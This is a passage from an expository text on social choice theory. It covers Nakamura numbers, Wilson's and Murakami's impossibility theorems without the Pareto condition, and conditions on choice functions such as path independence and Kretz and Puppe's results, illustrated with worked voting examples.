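In some groups, such as a company's shareholders, some people have more votes than others. Each winning coalition can leave out at most the total number of votes minus the quota. If a company requires 75% of the votes, each winning coalition leaves out at most 25%, so it takes at least four winning coalitions for every shareholder to be left out of at least one. Three options are therefore safe, however the shares are divided. If one shareholder has more than 25%, she belongs to every winning coalition, and any number of options is safe.

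Freixas and Kurz prove this lower bound and show that the exact number can be higher. One of their examples has 100 votes and a quota of 90. Ten people have nine votes each, four have two, and two have one. Each winning coalition can leave out at most ten votes, so the bound is 10. No winning coalition can leave out two of the people with nine votes, so it takes ten coalitions to leave out all of them. Each of these coalitions can leave out only one more vote, so none can also leave out a person with two. An eleventh coalition is needed, and it can leave out everyone who remains, so the Nakamura number is 11.

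They also give an upper bound, which depends on the largest number of votes that any one person has. This bound is 50 in the example, so it does little to narrow down the true number. The lower bound is more useful, and they prove that it becomes exact if we add enough people with one vote each and keep the quota at the same share of the total.

Finding the exact Nakamura number can be difficult. When the quota is half of the votes, the number is 2 exactly when the voters can be divided into two sides of equal weight. Deciding whether such a division exists is a well-known hard problem in computer science, and no known method is fast in every case. The difficulty hardly matters for a board with a dozen members, since a computer can check every division.

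### When abstaining is not the same as objecting

In practice, the Security Council departs from the Charter's text by not treating a permanent member's abstention as a veto. A resolution passes if it has nine votes and no permanent member votes against it. The decisive coalitions are the same as under the Charter's rule, since a coalition can be sure of winning only if it has at least nine members, including all the permanent ones. Each permanent member still has a veto. But cycles become possible if members abstain when they are indifferent.

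Suppose ten options are arranged in a circle and the five permanent members are indifferent among them. If each of the ten elected members ranks the options in order around the circle, starting from a different one, each option defeats the next by nine votes to one, forming a cycle. A cycle is impossible with nine or fewer options. No permanent member could oppose any step of it, so all five would have to be indifferent among its options. Each step would then need the support of at least nine of the ten elected members, so at most one member could fail to support it. With at most nine steps, at least one elected member would have to support them all, which is impossible because a ranking cannot contain a cycle.

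The five permanent members are unlikely to all be indifferent among ten resolutions, so this is of little practical concern for the Council. But it means that a collegium guarantees acyclicity only when a list of winning coalitions fully describes the rule. Ferejohn and Fishburn's test for cycles therefore uses combinations of supporters and opponents instead of such a list. When indifferent people have the same effect as opponents and the rule treats all options alike, their test reduces to Nakamura's, in which people's rankings can produce a cycle if each person is missing from at least one of the winning coalitions that form it.

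Banks used their result to characterise the acyclic rules that satisfy various combinations of neutrality, monotonicity and other conditions. Brown's theorem and Sen's liberal paradox follow as corollaries. In the liberal paradox, Ann and Ben each form a one-person winning coalition for one pair of alternatives. No one belongs to both coalitions, so individual rankings can produce a cycle in the social preference.

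### Options that vary continuously

Many choices involve infinitely many options. A tax rate can take any value in a range, and a budget can divide money among several purposes in any proportion. Nakamura's theorem does not rule out cycles in these cases if the rule's Nakamura number is finite, because there are more options than that number. But people's preferences over such options usually have some structure. For example, someone whose ideal tax rate is 20% will normally prefer 25% to 30%.

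In 1979 the economist Joseph Greenberg found how high the quota must be when preferences have this kind of structure. He assumed that the options form a closed and bounded region without gaps or dents, that preferences are continuous, and that anyone who prefers two options to x also prefers any mixture of them to x. If the region has d dimensions, a quota of q out of n people always leaves an undefeated option exactly when q is greater than nd/(d + 1). The same quota applies to d + 1 separate options, and Freixas and Kurz note that his result comes down to calculating the Nakamura number.

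By Greenberg's theorem, a simple majority is enough to guarantee an undefeated option when the choice is a single tax rate, but the quota must be more than two-thirds when there are two separate rates. There may still be cycles among the other options.

Dividing money among seven people is much harder, because a division has six dimensions (the first six shares determine the last). The quota must therefore be greater than six, so only unanimity is enough. In any division of the 70 coins, somebody has at least ten, and the other six people can take six of them and gain one each. Every division therefore loses to another under a six-vote rule, but none loses under unanimity.

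## Wilson's theorem without the Pareto condition

Most of the theorems so far keep weak Pareto and weaken the requirements on the social preference. A group that wants to keep a social ordering might instead drop weak Pareto, to see whether that condition is responsible for the impossibility results. The proofs of Gibbard's and Arrow's theorems use weak Pareto to show that a coalition with power over one pair of options also has power over other pairs.

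Arrow did not assume the Pareto condition at first. His 1951 theorem used two other conditions instead, as Holliday and Kelley (2020) recount in *A note on Murakami's theorems and incomplete social choice*. One was strict non-imposition, which requires that for any two options x and y, society strictly prefers x to y in at least one profile. The other was that extra support never hurts an option. Together they imply weak Pareto, because if society prefers x to y in some profile, it must still do so when everybody prefers x to y. So a group gains nothing by giving up weak Pareto if it keeps these two conditions.

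In 1972 the economist Robert Wilson dropped the condition about extra support and kept only a mild form of non-imposition, which requires that for any two options x and y, society ranks x at least as high as y in at least one profile. This excludes a rule that always puts y strictly above x, but it allows rules that ignore people's wishes or even go against them.

Wilson's theorem concerns a finite group with at least three options. If a rule works on every profile, always returns a social ordering, and satisfies independence and non-imposition, then one of the following is true:

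- All options tie in every profile.
- The rule has a dictator.
- The rule has an inverse dictator, a person whose every strict preference society reverses.

If one of the two people who rank the options x, y, z is an inverse dictator, society ranks them z, y, x, even if the other six people adopt her ranking. Once she learns how the rule works, she can become an ordinary dictator by submitting the reverse of her true ranking.

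*Arrow's Impossibility Without Unanimity* (2009) counts exactly 2n rules in the last two cases when there are n people and nobody is ever indifferent. Each person is the dictator in one rule and the inverse dictator in another.

Bengt Hansson proved in 1969 that a rule must declare every pair tied if it always returns an ordering and satisfies independence, anonymity (treating people alike) and neutrality (treating options alike). Bordes, Hammond and Le Breton (2004) derive this from Wilson's theorem in *Social Welfare Functionals on Restricted Domains and in Economic Environments*. Neutrality implies non-imposition, because if society prefers x to y in some profile, it must prefer y to x when everyone's ranking has the two options swapped. Anonymity then excludes both kinds of dictator that Wilson's theorem allows, which leaves only the rule that ties every pair.

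### Murakami's earlier version

Yasusuke Murakami had already proved nearly all of this in his book *Logic and Social Choice* (1968). He assumed strict non-imposition and concluded that the rule has a dictator or an inverse dictator. Total indifference does not appear in his theorem because it violates strict non-imposition.

Wilson's non-imposition condition is weaker than Murakami's, but Holliday and Kelley show that the two are equivalent for any rule that satisfies independence, always returns a transitive preference and ranks one option strictly above another in at least one profile. Writers after Wilson were therefore mistaken when they cited his weaker condition as a reason to call his theorem the stronger of the two.

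To see why, suppose society strictly prefers x to y in one profile. By non-imposition, it finds a third option z at least as good as x in another profile. We can give each person a ranking that matches the first profile on x and y and the second on z and x, because no views on these two pairs can contradict each other. By independence, society then finds z at least as good as x and strictly prefers x to y, so it strictly prefers z to y. We can replace y in the same way, and a few such replacements take us from x and y to any other pair. The two theorems therefore differ only in that Wilson lists total indifference as a third outcome and Murakami excludes it from the start.

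Malawski and Zhou (1994) also overlooked Murakami's book. They explain in *A note on social choice theory without the Pareto principle* that, after a journal had accepted their paper, Bernard Monjardet told them at a conference that the book contained a weak version of their main result. The editor was still willing to publish the paper, but they withdrew it and sent it to another journal.

### From non-imposition to Pareto

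Malawski and Zhou's result leads quickly to Wilson's theorem. They prove that if a rule satisfies independence and non-imposition and always produces a social ordering, then it either always makes society indifferent among all alternatives, satisfies weak Pareto, or satisfies the reverse of weak Pareto, under which society strictly prefers y to x whenever everyone strictly prefers x to y.

Suppose the rule does not always produce total indifference, so that every strict preference occurs in some profile. Take a profile in which everyone prefers x to y. Because social preference is complete, society finds x at least as good as y or y at least as good as x.

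Suppose society finds x at least as good as y when everyone strictly prefers x to y, and let z be a third option. In some profile, society strictly prefers y to z. We move x to the top of every ranking in that profile and keep everyone's ranking of y against z. By independence, society still strictly prefers y to z. It also finds x at least as good as y, so it strictly prefers x to z. By independence again, it does so whenever everyone strictly prefers x to z. The same method lets us replace x with another option, and repeating these steps gives weak Pareto for every pair.

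If society instead finds y at least as good as x, we use a profile in which society strictly prefers z to y, and again put x at the top of every ranking. Society then strictly prefers z to x, although everyone prefers x to z. This reversal extends to every pair as well, which gives the reverse of weak Pareto.

By Arrow's theorem, a rule that satisfies weak Pareto has a dictator. If a rule instead satisfies the reverse of weak Pareto, we invert its social ordering in every profile. The new rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, so it has a dictator, who is an inverse dictator under the original rule.

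Malawski and Zhou conclude that the Pareto principle in Arrow's theorem is "virtually redundant". It rules out only total indifference and the inverse dictator, and few groups would want either.

In *A necessary and sufficient condition for Wilson's impossibility theorem with strict non-imposition*, Tanaka (2003) replaces independence with a weaker condition. In its normal form, if x beats y, x must still beat y when its supporters stay the same and everyone who was indifferent joins them. In its inverse form, if x loses to y, x must still lose after the same change. Under strict non-imposition, a rule that always returns an ordering meets one of these forms if and only if it has a dictator or an inverse dictator. However, Tanaka's condition requires every pair to follow the same form, so it assumes the division between Pareto and its reverse that Malawski and Zhou derive.

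### Which profiles the theorem needs

Wilson's theorem assumes that the rule handles every profile, including some that economists think unlikely. Bordes and colleagues show that the result still holds in many economic settings where people care only about their own goods and public goods, and always want more. It fails when there is a single private good. If each of the seven people wants only as many coins as possible, only one profile of preferences over the ways of dividing 70 coins is possible. Independence restricts the rule only across different profiles, so it has no effect here, and the group can, for example, rank the divisions by their smallest share.

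The close link between the two theorems also depends on which profiles are allowed. Campbell and Kelly (2003), in *On the Arrow and Wilson impossibility theorems*, give restricted sets of profiles on which Arrow's conclusion holds but Wilson's fails, and others on which the reverse is true. Weak Pareto is redundant when people may have any rankings, but not always when the profiles are restricted.

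### Fixing some comparisons in advance

A group could also give up non-imposition. Many organisations rank some matters above others whatever their members think. For example, a charity's founding document may put the charity's purpose ahead of everything else.

Wilson's second theorem describes what is then possible. The options fall into blocks, which are ranked in a fixed order. Each block of three or more options has a dictator, an inverse dictator or permanent indifference. Mossel and Tamuz (2009) point out in *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem* that a block of two can use any rule, including majority rule, since a single pair cannot violate transitivity or independence.

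Say that x can match y if society ranks x at least as high as y in at least one profile. If x can match y and y can match z, then x can match z, because we can combine the two profiles as before. Two options are in the same block if each can match the other. If x can match y but y cannot match x, society always ranks x strictly above y. Non-imposition holds within each block, so Wilson's first theorem applies to any block of at least three options.

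Suppose the seven people run a housing cooperative whose rules place three safety repairs, x, y and z, above two improvements, a garden and a bicycle shed. They rank the repairs as in the original example, and four of the seven prefer the garden to the shed. One of the three people who rank the repairs y, z, x is the dictator over the repairs, and a majority vote decides between the garden and the shed. The cooperative's ordering is therefore y, z, x, garden, shed. This ordering stays the same even if all seven prefer the garden to every repair. If there were a third improvement, the improvements could have their own dictator, who could be a different person.

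Five options form ten pairs, and the division into blocks determines how many of them are open to a vote:

| Sizes of the blocks | Pairs fixed in advance | Pairs under one person or always tied | Pairs open to any rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 and 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 and 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 3, 1 and 1 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 2, 2 and 1 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 1 and 1 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Five blocks of 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

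Imposition therefore lets the group have an ordering, independence and equal votes without a dictator, but it fixes most comparisons regardless of how people vote. At most two of the ten comparisons depend on the votes when there are five options, and at most five of the 45 when there are ten.

Mossel and Tamuz also work out what can happen when a dictator is indifferent. The remaining people then face the same problem over the options she ties, so their rule again has blocks in a fixed order and a new dictator, inverse dictator or permanent tie in each large block. In their example, a chief executive ranks four options. If she is indifferent between x and y, a subordinate decides, and if he is indifferent too, x is ranked above y. If she is indifferent between z and w, the rest of the staff vote. But she could not let three different people decide x against y, y against z, and x against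 z, because their answers might form a cycle. The result resembles Blau and Deb's hierarchy of vetoes, except that the person at the top can impose her strict preferences as well as block other people's.

### Weaker rationality without Pareto

Removing weak Pareto matters much more when the social preference need not be an ordering. The equivalence between the two kinds of non-imposition fails even for complete and quasi-transitive preferences. In Holliday and Kelley's counterexample, one person decides between two particular options, and society is indifferent between the options in every other pair. At most one pair is ranked strictly, so strict social preference is transitive.

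We can replace that one person with a majority. The seven people then rank x above y by 4 votes to 3, and z always ties with both. This rule satisfies independence and non-imposition, treats everyone alike and has no oligarchy. Gibbard's theorem does not apply because the rule violates weak Pareto, since z and x tie even if all seven people prefer z.

Acyclicity allows a more useful rule of this kind. Suppose z is the status quo, and a majority vote decides between z and each proposal, but two proposals always tie with each other. Society's preferences cannot form a cycle, because a cycle would need a strict preference between two proposals. For the seven people, y defeats z and z defeats x, both by 5 to 2, so only y is undefeated. The rule works for any number of proposals, and nobody can veto a comparison with the status quo.

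Committees that vote each proposal up or down work much like this. The weakness is that if two proposals x and y both defeat z, the rule accepts either, even if everyone on the committee prefers y to x.

These two rules avoid oligarchies and veto-holders only by never ranking certain pairs. Strict non-imposition would exclude them, but on its own it does not restore weak Pareto. Suppose society strictly prefers x to y when Ann prefers x to y and Ben prefers y to x, and otherwise declares a tie. Strict social preference is transitive because it is the intersection of Ann's strict preference and the reverse of Ben's. Society can strictly prefer any option to any other, yet two options tie whenever everybody agrees on how to rank them. So Murakami's division into rules that follow unanimous preferences and rules that reverse them depends on more than quasi-transitivity.

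If the rule is also monotonic, strict non-imposition does imply weak Pareto, by the argument given for Arrow's 1951 conditions. Gibbard's theorem and Blair and Pollak's theorem then apply unchanged. A group that wants to avoid their conclusions by dropping weak Pareto must either never rank some option above some other, whatever its members prefer, or let support for an option count against it.

Several economists have looked for conditions between these extremes. Fountain and Suzumura (1982) study the quasi-transitive case in *Collective choice rules without the Pareto principle*. In *Quasitransitive Social Choice Without the Pareto Principle*, Williamson (1981) divides the options into two groups. The first contains every option that at least one other option can never defeat, and the second contains the rest, on which the Pareto condition holds. He then divides the first group in the same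 way, and repeats this until the group is empty or stops changing. For instance, if nothing can defeat a status quo z, x and y can still follow Sen's rule between themselves. The method needs a further condition such as monotonicity, because under the rule for Ann and Ben every option can defeat every other, but unanimity still produces a tie.

For acyclic preferences, Blau and Deb's theorem does not require weak Pareto, but it requires neutrality and monotonicity. Blair and Pollak's theorem requires neither of these, and Kelsey (1984), in *Acyclic Choice without the Pareto Principle*, extended it by replacing weak Pareto with weaker conditions. The status quo rule shows that non-imposition alone would not guarantee anyone a veto over every pair. Cato (2012), in *Social choice without the Pareto principle*, applied Murakami's two-step method more widely. He first asked which conditions force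 a rule to follow or reverse unanimous preferences, then derived impossibility results for Suzumura consistency, quasi-transitivity, interval orders and acyclicity, among others.

### Transitive but incomplete preferences

Malawski and Zhou use completeness in their proof to conclude that society must find one of x and y at least as good as the other. Holliday and Kelley dropped that assumption and kept transitivity, independence, non-imposition and the requirement of a strict social preference in at least one profile. This allows a third kind of rule, under which society leaves a pair unranked whenever everyone has the same strict preference over it.

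In their example, society ranks x above y when one particular member is indifferent between them and a second particular member prefers x, and it leaves all other pairs unranked. If the first member is never indifferent, society ranks no alternatives.

To exclude such rules, Holliday and Kelley add minimal comparability, a condition that Cato proposed in 2018. It requires society to rank or tie at least one pair of alternatives in every profile. The third kind of rule violates it when everyone has the same ranking without ties. If a rule satisfies weak Pareto, it has an oligarchy by Weymark's theorem. Two oligarchs with exactly opposite rankings would leave every pair neither ranked nor tied, so there can be only one oligarch, who is a dictator. The same argument with the social preference reversed covers the remaining case, so the result is again a dictator or an inverse dictator.

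Minimal comparability is more demanding than it looks. The strong Pareto rule violates it for the seven people, who disagree about all three pairs. Anyone who accepts unranked pairs because people disagree should expect them to sometimes disagree about every pair, and it is hard to see why the rule must then rank one of them.

Holliday and Kelley also prove the result under a better-motivated condition. For every unranked pair, there must be a third option that society ranks against one of the two but not against the other, like the discounted beach holiday in the small improvement argument. But the list must contain such an option in every profile, and a short list may not.

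### Where the conflict lies

In Wilson's theorem, the conflict is among a collective ordering, independence and non-imposition. Majority rule can fail to produce an ordering, and the Borda count violates independence. The housing cooperative's rule satisfies both conditions but violates non-imposition, because it fixes some comparisons in advance. If the cooperative replaced its dictator with another majority vote, the cycle among the repairs would return.

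The theorem does not show which of the three conditions to give up, so someone who wants to keep the ordering can weaken independence instead. Coban and Sanver find in *Social Choice without the Pareto Principle under Weak Independence* that many rules satisfying a weaker form of independence produce orderings without concentrating power in one person.

The theorem also doesn't show that weak Pareto is blameless in every other impossibility result. In Sen's liberal paradox, Ann's and Ben's powers produce a cycle only because weak Pareto supplies the two steps on which they agree. Giving up weak Pareto removes this conflict, but it sometimes means overriding a preference that Ann and Ben share.

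## Replacing the social ranking with a choice function

Wilson's theorem, like the ones before it, concerns rules that produce a social preference. But a club that needs a treasurer only has to pick one candidate and doesn't need to rank the others. In the early 1970s Thomas Schwartz and Charles Plott criticised the demand that a group's choices come from a social preference. A rule could instead turn people's rankings directly into a choice function, which names one or more acceptable options from every menu.

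A choice function alone guarantees very little. A town council could choose only the library when the options are a library and a car park, but only the car park when a swimming pool is added. Economists have therefore imposed conditions on how choices from different sets of options must relate to each other.

### Five conditions on choices

C(S) is the set of options acceptable from the menu S, and C(S) always has at least one member. S ⊆ T means that everything in S is also in T, S ∩ T is what the two have in common, and S ∪ T is the two combined.

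| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Contraction (α) | An acceptable option stays acceptable when other options leave the menu | If S ⊆ T, then C(T) ∩ S ⊆ C(S) |
| Expansion (γ) | An option acceptable from each of two menus is acceptable from the two combined | C(S) ∩ C(T) ⊆ C(S ∪ T) |
| Strong expansion (β) | If a smaller menu contains anything acceptable from a larger one, everything acceptable from the smaller menu is acceptable from the larger | If S ⊆ T and C(T) ∩ S is not empty, then C(S) ⊆ C(T) |
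| Aizerman's condition | When only rejected options leave, no other rejected option becomes acceptable | If C(T) ⊆ S ⊆ T, then C(S) ⊆ C(T) |
| Path independence | Choosing from parts of a menu, and then among the winners, gives the same result as choosing from the whole menu | C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ C(T)) |

Plurality voting violates α. Among the seven people, y has three first places and x and z have two each, so y wins. If z withdraws, x beats y by 4 votes to 3, so y is no longer acceptable.

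A couple can violate γ by accepting any holiday that is at least one partner's favourite among those available. Suppose the first partner ranks the options beach, city, mountains, and the second ranks them mountains, city, beach. The couple accept the city when the only alternative is the beach, because the second partner prefers it to the beach. They also accept it when the only alternative is the mountains, because the first partner prefers it to the mountains. But when all three are available, the city is neither partner's favourite, so they reject it.

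Sen's Pareto extension rule violates β. Suppose one person ranks the options y, x, z and the other ranks them x, z, y. From y and z alone, the rule chooses both. If x joins the menu, z drops out because both people prefer x to it, but y stays. β requires that if two options are both chosen from a menu, adding options must leave either both chosen or neither.

Aizerman's condition does allow it, but the five-vote rule violates that condition. Under this rule, the seven people accept only y from the full menu. Without z, x becomes acceptable too, because x and y tie. The same tie made the rule's result depend on the order of votes, so the rule also violates path independence.

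Path independence is equivalent to α and Aizerman's condition together. Suppose both hold, and a group splits a menu T into two parts, chooses from each, and then chooses from the remaining options. By α, everything acceptable from T is acceptable from the part that contains it, so the first round eliminates only options that the group would reject from T. By α again, everything acceptable from T is still acceptable in the final round, and by Aizerman's condition no other option is.

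For the converse, suppose path independence holds. If x is acceptable from T, it must survive whichever first round it is in, so it is acceptable from any smaller menu S that contains it. This gives α. Now suppose the smaller menu S contains everything acceptable from T. By α, all of it is in C(S) too. If the group chooses from T and from S separately and then combines the winners, the final menu is C(S), and choosing from C(S) gives C(S) again. By path independence, this equals C(T), so Aizerman's condition holds.

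β implies both γ and Aizerman's condition. If x is acceptable from S and from T, something acceptable from the combined menu must lie in S or in T, and β then makes x acceptable from the combined menu as well. And if everything acceptable from T lies in S, β applies directly.

### Getting a ranking back from the choices

*Choice functions over a finite set* (Moulin, 1985) collects the main results on which choice functions come from which kinds of preference. In the table, a linear order is a ranking without ties.

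| Conditions that hold | The options acceptable from each menu | Example |
|---|---|---|
| α and β | The best options of an ordering | Borda ranking of the full list |
| α, γ and Aizerman's condition | The undefeated options of a complete quasi-transitive relation | Sen's Pareto extension rule |
| α and γ | The undefeated options of a complete acyclic relation | Five-vote rule for seven people and three options |
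| α and Aizerman's condition (path independence) | The top options of several linear orders, collected together | Accepting each partner's favourite |
| α | Always include the top option of one fixed linear order | Accepting any of three options that at least three of seven people rank first on the menu |

The first four rows are equivalences. Kretz and Puppe state the last as an equivalence too, but the converse is false. Suppose the linear order is x, y, z, and a group accepts x and y from the full menu but only the higher-ranked option from each pair. Its choices always include the highest-ranked option available, but they violate α because the group accepts y from the full menu and not from x and y alone.

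The result for α and γ has a short proof. Say that x defeats y if x is the only acceptable option when the menu is x and y. If an option is acceptable from a menu, then by α it is acceptable from every pair it forms with another option on that menu, so nothing on the menu defeats it. Conversely, if nothing on the menu defeats an option, it is acceptable from each of those pairs, and by γ it is acceptable from their union, which is the whole menu. The acceptable options are therefore exactly the undefeated ones. Every menu has at least one acceptable option, so the defeat relation is acyclic. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) credits the characterisation to Sen in 1971 and says that economists have called these choice functions rationalizable, binary, normal and reasonable.

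A choice function that satisfies α and γ is equivalent to an acyclic social preference, because the choices between pairs determine the preference and the preference determines all the choices. The theorems on veto-holders and the Nakamura number therefore apply to it unchanged, and a group that stops ranking options can avoid them only if it also gives up α or γ.

Restricting independence to pairs doesn't help either. Arrow's original version required the choice from a menu of any size to depend only on how people rank the options on that menu. Kretz and Puppe point out that when α and γ hold, this is no stronger than independence for pairs, because the choices from pairs determine the choices from all larger menus.

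If the group keeps α but replaces γ with Aizerman's condition, its choices may no longer come from a single relation. For example, the couple who accept each partner's favourite accept both options from every pair. A relation that produced these choices would have to tie all three holidays, which would make the city acceptable from the full menu. The couple reject the city from that menu because it is neither partner's favourite.

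The choices come from several linear orders, as M. A. Aizerman and A. V. Malishevski proved in 1981. Lahiri's *A Consequence of Chernoff and Outcasting* gives a simpler proof by induction. We can also construct the orders directly. Suppose x is acceptable from a menu S. We rank all the options from the top down, at each step choosing one that is acceptable from those still unranked. As long as we can, we choose one outside S. When every acceptable option lies in S, Aizerman's condition guarantees that x is among them, so we rank x next and then continue with any acceptable options.

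In the resulting order, x is the top option in S. On any other menu, the top option was acceptable from a set containing that menu when we ranked it, so by α it is acceptable from the menu too. If we construct such an order for every menu and every option acceptable from it, then the options acceptable from a menu are exactly those that rank top on it in at least one of the orders.

### Arrow's path and Plott's condition

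Plott believed that Arrow required a social ordering largely so that the final choice would not depend on the path taken to it, and in 1973 he proposed requiring this path independence directly.

Path independence matters most to groups that cannot consider every option at once. *Impossibility theorems without collective rationality* (Blair, Bordes and colleagues, 1976) notes that groups have to choose among many options in stages, because comparing them all together is impractical. Path independence then rules out some kinds of arbitrariness, such as a bias towards the status quo, and gives members no reason to fight over the agenda.

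A group doesn't need an ordering for this. The couple end up with the beach and the mountains however a travel agent divides up the three holidays. Plott showed that choices come from a quasi-transitive preference exactly when two conditions hold. The choices must be path independent, and an option that is among those chosen in every pairwise choice on a menu must also be among those chosen from the whole menu. Without the second condition, choices can be path independent even when no social preference generates them.

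But this works only if the group carries all the acceptable options forward to the next round. If every round must instead produce exactly one winner, α implies β. When the winner from a large menu is also on a smaller menu drawn from it, α makes it acceptable there, so it must be the only winner there too. The choices then follow a linear order. Since path independence implies α, Arrow's theorem applies and somebody is a dictator. So Arrow was right that a committee that eliminates one of two options at each vote needs an ordering if its result is never to depend on the order of votes.

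### A veto-holder without a social preference

Plott wrote that without the demand for a social preference, "the immediate impossibility result discovered by Arrow is avoided", but he warned that the two kinds of condition differ only slightly. His example of a rule that avoids Arrow's result accepts every Pareto optimal option, meaning every option where nobody can do better without somebody doing worse. Like Sen's rule, it has the defect of rejecting very little when people disagree.

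Blair and three other economists found separately that the defect is general, and they combined their work in one paper. They proved that with at least three people and three options, every path-independent rule that works on every profile and satisfies weak Pareto and independence for choices from pairs gives somebody a veto. If the veto-holder strictly prefers x to y, x is acceptable when the menu is x and y.

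The proof uses Gibbard's theorem. Suppose only x is acceptable from x and y, and only y from y and z. If the group first chooses between y and z, it then chooses between x and y, and the result is x. If it first chooses between x and y, it then chooses between x and z. Path independence requires the same result in either order, so only x is acceptable from x and z. The choices from pairs therefore form a complete and quasi-transitive relation, which has an oligarchy by Gibbard's theorem. By α, if all the oligarchs prefer x to y, then y is unacceptable from every menu that contains x.

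An oligarch's veto is slightly weaker here than under a social preference, because it covers pairs and need not extend to longer menus. If the rule treats the seven people alike, all of them are oligarchs, so every pair is tied. With only three options, the rule could still reject the option with the fewest Borda points from the full menu whenever all the pairs tie and there is a single lowest scorer. It would then reject x, although x is the favourite of two oligarchs.

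This rule is path independent and lets the group reduce three options to two, but not to one. If y were the only option acceptable from all three, Aizerman's condition would make y the only one acceptable from x and y, and the people who prefer x to y can veto that.

Keeping α and giving up Aizerman's condition doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the group chooses only x from {x, y}, only y from {y, z}, and only z from {z, w}. By α, it must reject y, z and w from {x, y, z, w}, which leaves x as the only acceptable option. By α again, x must be acceptable in {x, w}, so w cannot defeat x. The same argument works for a chain of any length, so α alone makes pairwise choices acyclic, and the theorems on veto-holders apply under their usual conditions. For example, Blair and colleagues show that with at least four people, α, weak Pareto, independence and positive responsiveness together imply that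 someone has a veto.

They concluded that requiring a social preference is not what causes the impossibility results. α is appealing in practice because it lets a group forget about an option once it has rejected it from a shortlist, but imposing α is enough to bring back the vetoes.

Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, reprints the paper with another of his own from 1976, which identifies more exactly which part of α leads to a veto-holder. If x defeats y when they are the only two options, α makes y unacceptable from every menu that contains x. This consequence of α is enough to imply a veto-holder under the same conditions. A slightly weaker requirement says that y may be acceptable from a larger menu as long as x is acceptable too, and Suzumura proves that some rule satisfies this requirement and all the other conditions without giving anyone a veto.

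One rule that does so accepts every option that can reach each of the others through a chain of majority wins or ties. For the seven people, it accepts x, y and z from the full menu, because each can reach the others round the cycle. From any pair, it accepts the majority winner. Nobody has a veto, but the rule violates α because it accepts y from the full menu and not when only x and y are available.

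It can also accept an option when everyone prefers another available one. Suppose a new option w comes immediately below x in all seven rankings. Then w beats y by 4 votes to 3, which makes it part of the cycle, so the group accepts it. Weak Pareto for pairs does not prevent this. Suzumura adds that the weaker requirement does not resolve Sen's liberal paradox if the Pareto condition applies to every menu.

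### Combining people's choices instead of their rankings

In all these results, people submit rankings. Kretz and Puppe instead ask each person for a choice function, which need not come from a ranking. The group's choices must satisfy every consistency condition that people's choices satisfy. If everyone submits the same choice function, the group must adopt it.

Under Kretz and Puppe's independence condition, whether the group accepts x from a menu may depend only on who accepts x from that menu. They also require that the group never stop accepting x because more people accept it. Their independence condition is stronger than Arrow's, which lets the choice from a menu depend on people's full rankings of the options on it. For example, a person's ranking of three holidays also determines what she would accept from each pair of them. Under their condition, a rule may not use that information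 to decide whether the group accepts the city holiday from all three.

The difference is enough to exclude Sen's rule. Suppose one partner ranks the holidays beach, city, mountains and the other ranks them mountains, city, beach. Sen's rule accepts the city because neither of the other holidays is better for both partners. If the second partner then moves the city to last place, both prefer the beach to it, so Sen's rule rejects it. But neither partner would accept the city from the full menu before or after the change, so Kretz and Puppe's condition requires the result to stay the same.

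They think this casts doubt on whether Sen's rule and other oligarchic rules should count as independent aggregation. It could equally be a reason to doubt their condition, since it seems relevant to where the partners should go that both now prefer the beach to the city. Kretz and Puppe agree that the condition is strong.

Majority voting satisfies their condition but often selects no option. When the seven people each accept only their favourite from the full menu, y gets three acceptances and x and z get two each, so none has a majority. If half the votes are enough and there are at least three options, majority voting is guaranteed to select something only when there are two people, or four people and three options. Kretz and Puppe also limit the two-person case to three options, but the number of options makes no difference there because a single acceptance is half the votes.

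If people's choices and the group's must satisfy both α and γ, only a dictatorship is possible. The argument resembles Gibbard's. A coalition is sufficient for x on a menu if the group accepts x when exactly that coalition does. Suppose G is sufficient for x on {x, y} and H is sufficient for x on {x, z}. If exactly the members of G accept x from {x, y} and exactly the members of H accept x from {x, z}, then people in both coalitions must accept x from {x, y, z}, by γ, and everyone else must reject it, by α. The group accepts x from both pairs, so by γ it also accepts x from {x, y, z}. The overlap of G and H is therefore sufficient for x on {x, y, z} and, by α, on both pairs.

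In Gibbard's proof, the members of an oligarchy can produce a tie by disagreeing, but here they cannot. If the members of G accept only x from x and y, and everyone else accepts only y, the whole group must accept at least one of the two alternatives. So either G is sufficient for x or the rest are sufficient for y.

The same coalitions are therefore sufficient for every option. If G were sufficient for x but not for y, the people outside G would also be sufficient for x, and so would their overlap with G, which is empty. The group would then accept x when nobody did.

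Suppose Ann belongs to the smallest sufficient coalition. Either Ann alone is sufficient or everyone else together is. The others can't be, because their overlap with the smallest coalition would then be a smaller sufficient coalition. So Ann alone is sufficient, and no coalition without her is, since its overlap with her is empty. The group's choices from pairs are therefore exactly Ann's, and α and γ extend this to every menu. She has more power than Arrow's dictator because the group also copies her ties.

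Kretz and Puppe attribute most of this to γ. With at least four options, γ alone makes the group follow one person on every menu except the full one. On the full menu, the group must accept everything that person accepts but may accept more. For instance, a committee could follow Ann on every smaller menu and accept anything that any member accepts from the full one.

If the choices must be path independent instead, oligarchies become possible, in which the group accepts whatever at least one oligarch accepts. Kretz and Puppe call the linear orders behind a person's path-independent choice function that person's "selves", and the group's selves are all those of its oligarchs. If all seven people are oligarchs, they accept x, y and z from the full menu. They can no longer use Borda points to reject x, because the points depend on more than who accepts x.

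The oligarchy disappears only when the group gives up both expansion conditions. If the group only has to choose at least one option from every menu, and its rule treats all people alike and all options alike, the group can accept an option whenever enough people do. With n people and m options on the menu, the required number can be at most n/m, rounded up. If it were higher, people could spread their acceptances so evenly that no option had enough. For seven people, the limit is four acceptances on a menu of two options and three on a menu of three.

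If the group also wants α, an option that meets the quota for the full list must meet the quota for every shorter list. The quota for pairs therefore cannot be higher than the quota for the full list. With three options on the full list, any three people can make an option acceptable from a pair, so one option defeats another only if at least five people reject the loser. When everyone has a strict ranking, this is the same as the five-vote rule. As the list grows, the number of votes needed to defeat an option rises exactly as it does for social preferences under Nakamura's theorem.

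So giving up γ does not let the group decide pairs by smaller majorities. On longer menus, the quota rule can even reject a compromise that everyone ranks second. Suppose four people rank the options x, y, z and three rank them z, y, x. The five-vote rule accepts all three options, but the quota rule rejects y because nobody ranks it first.

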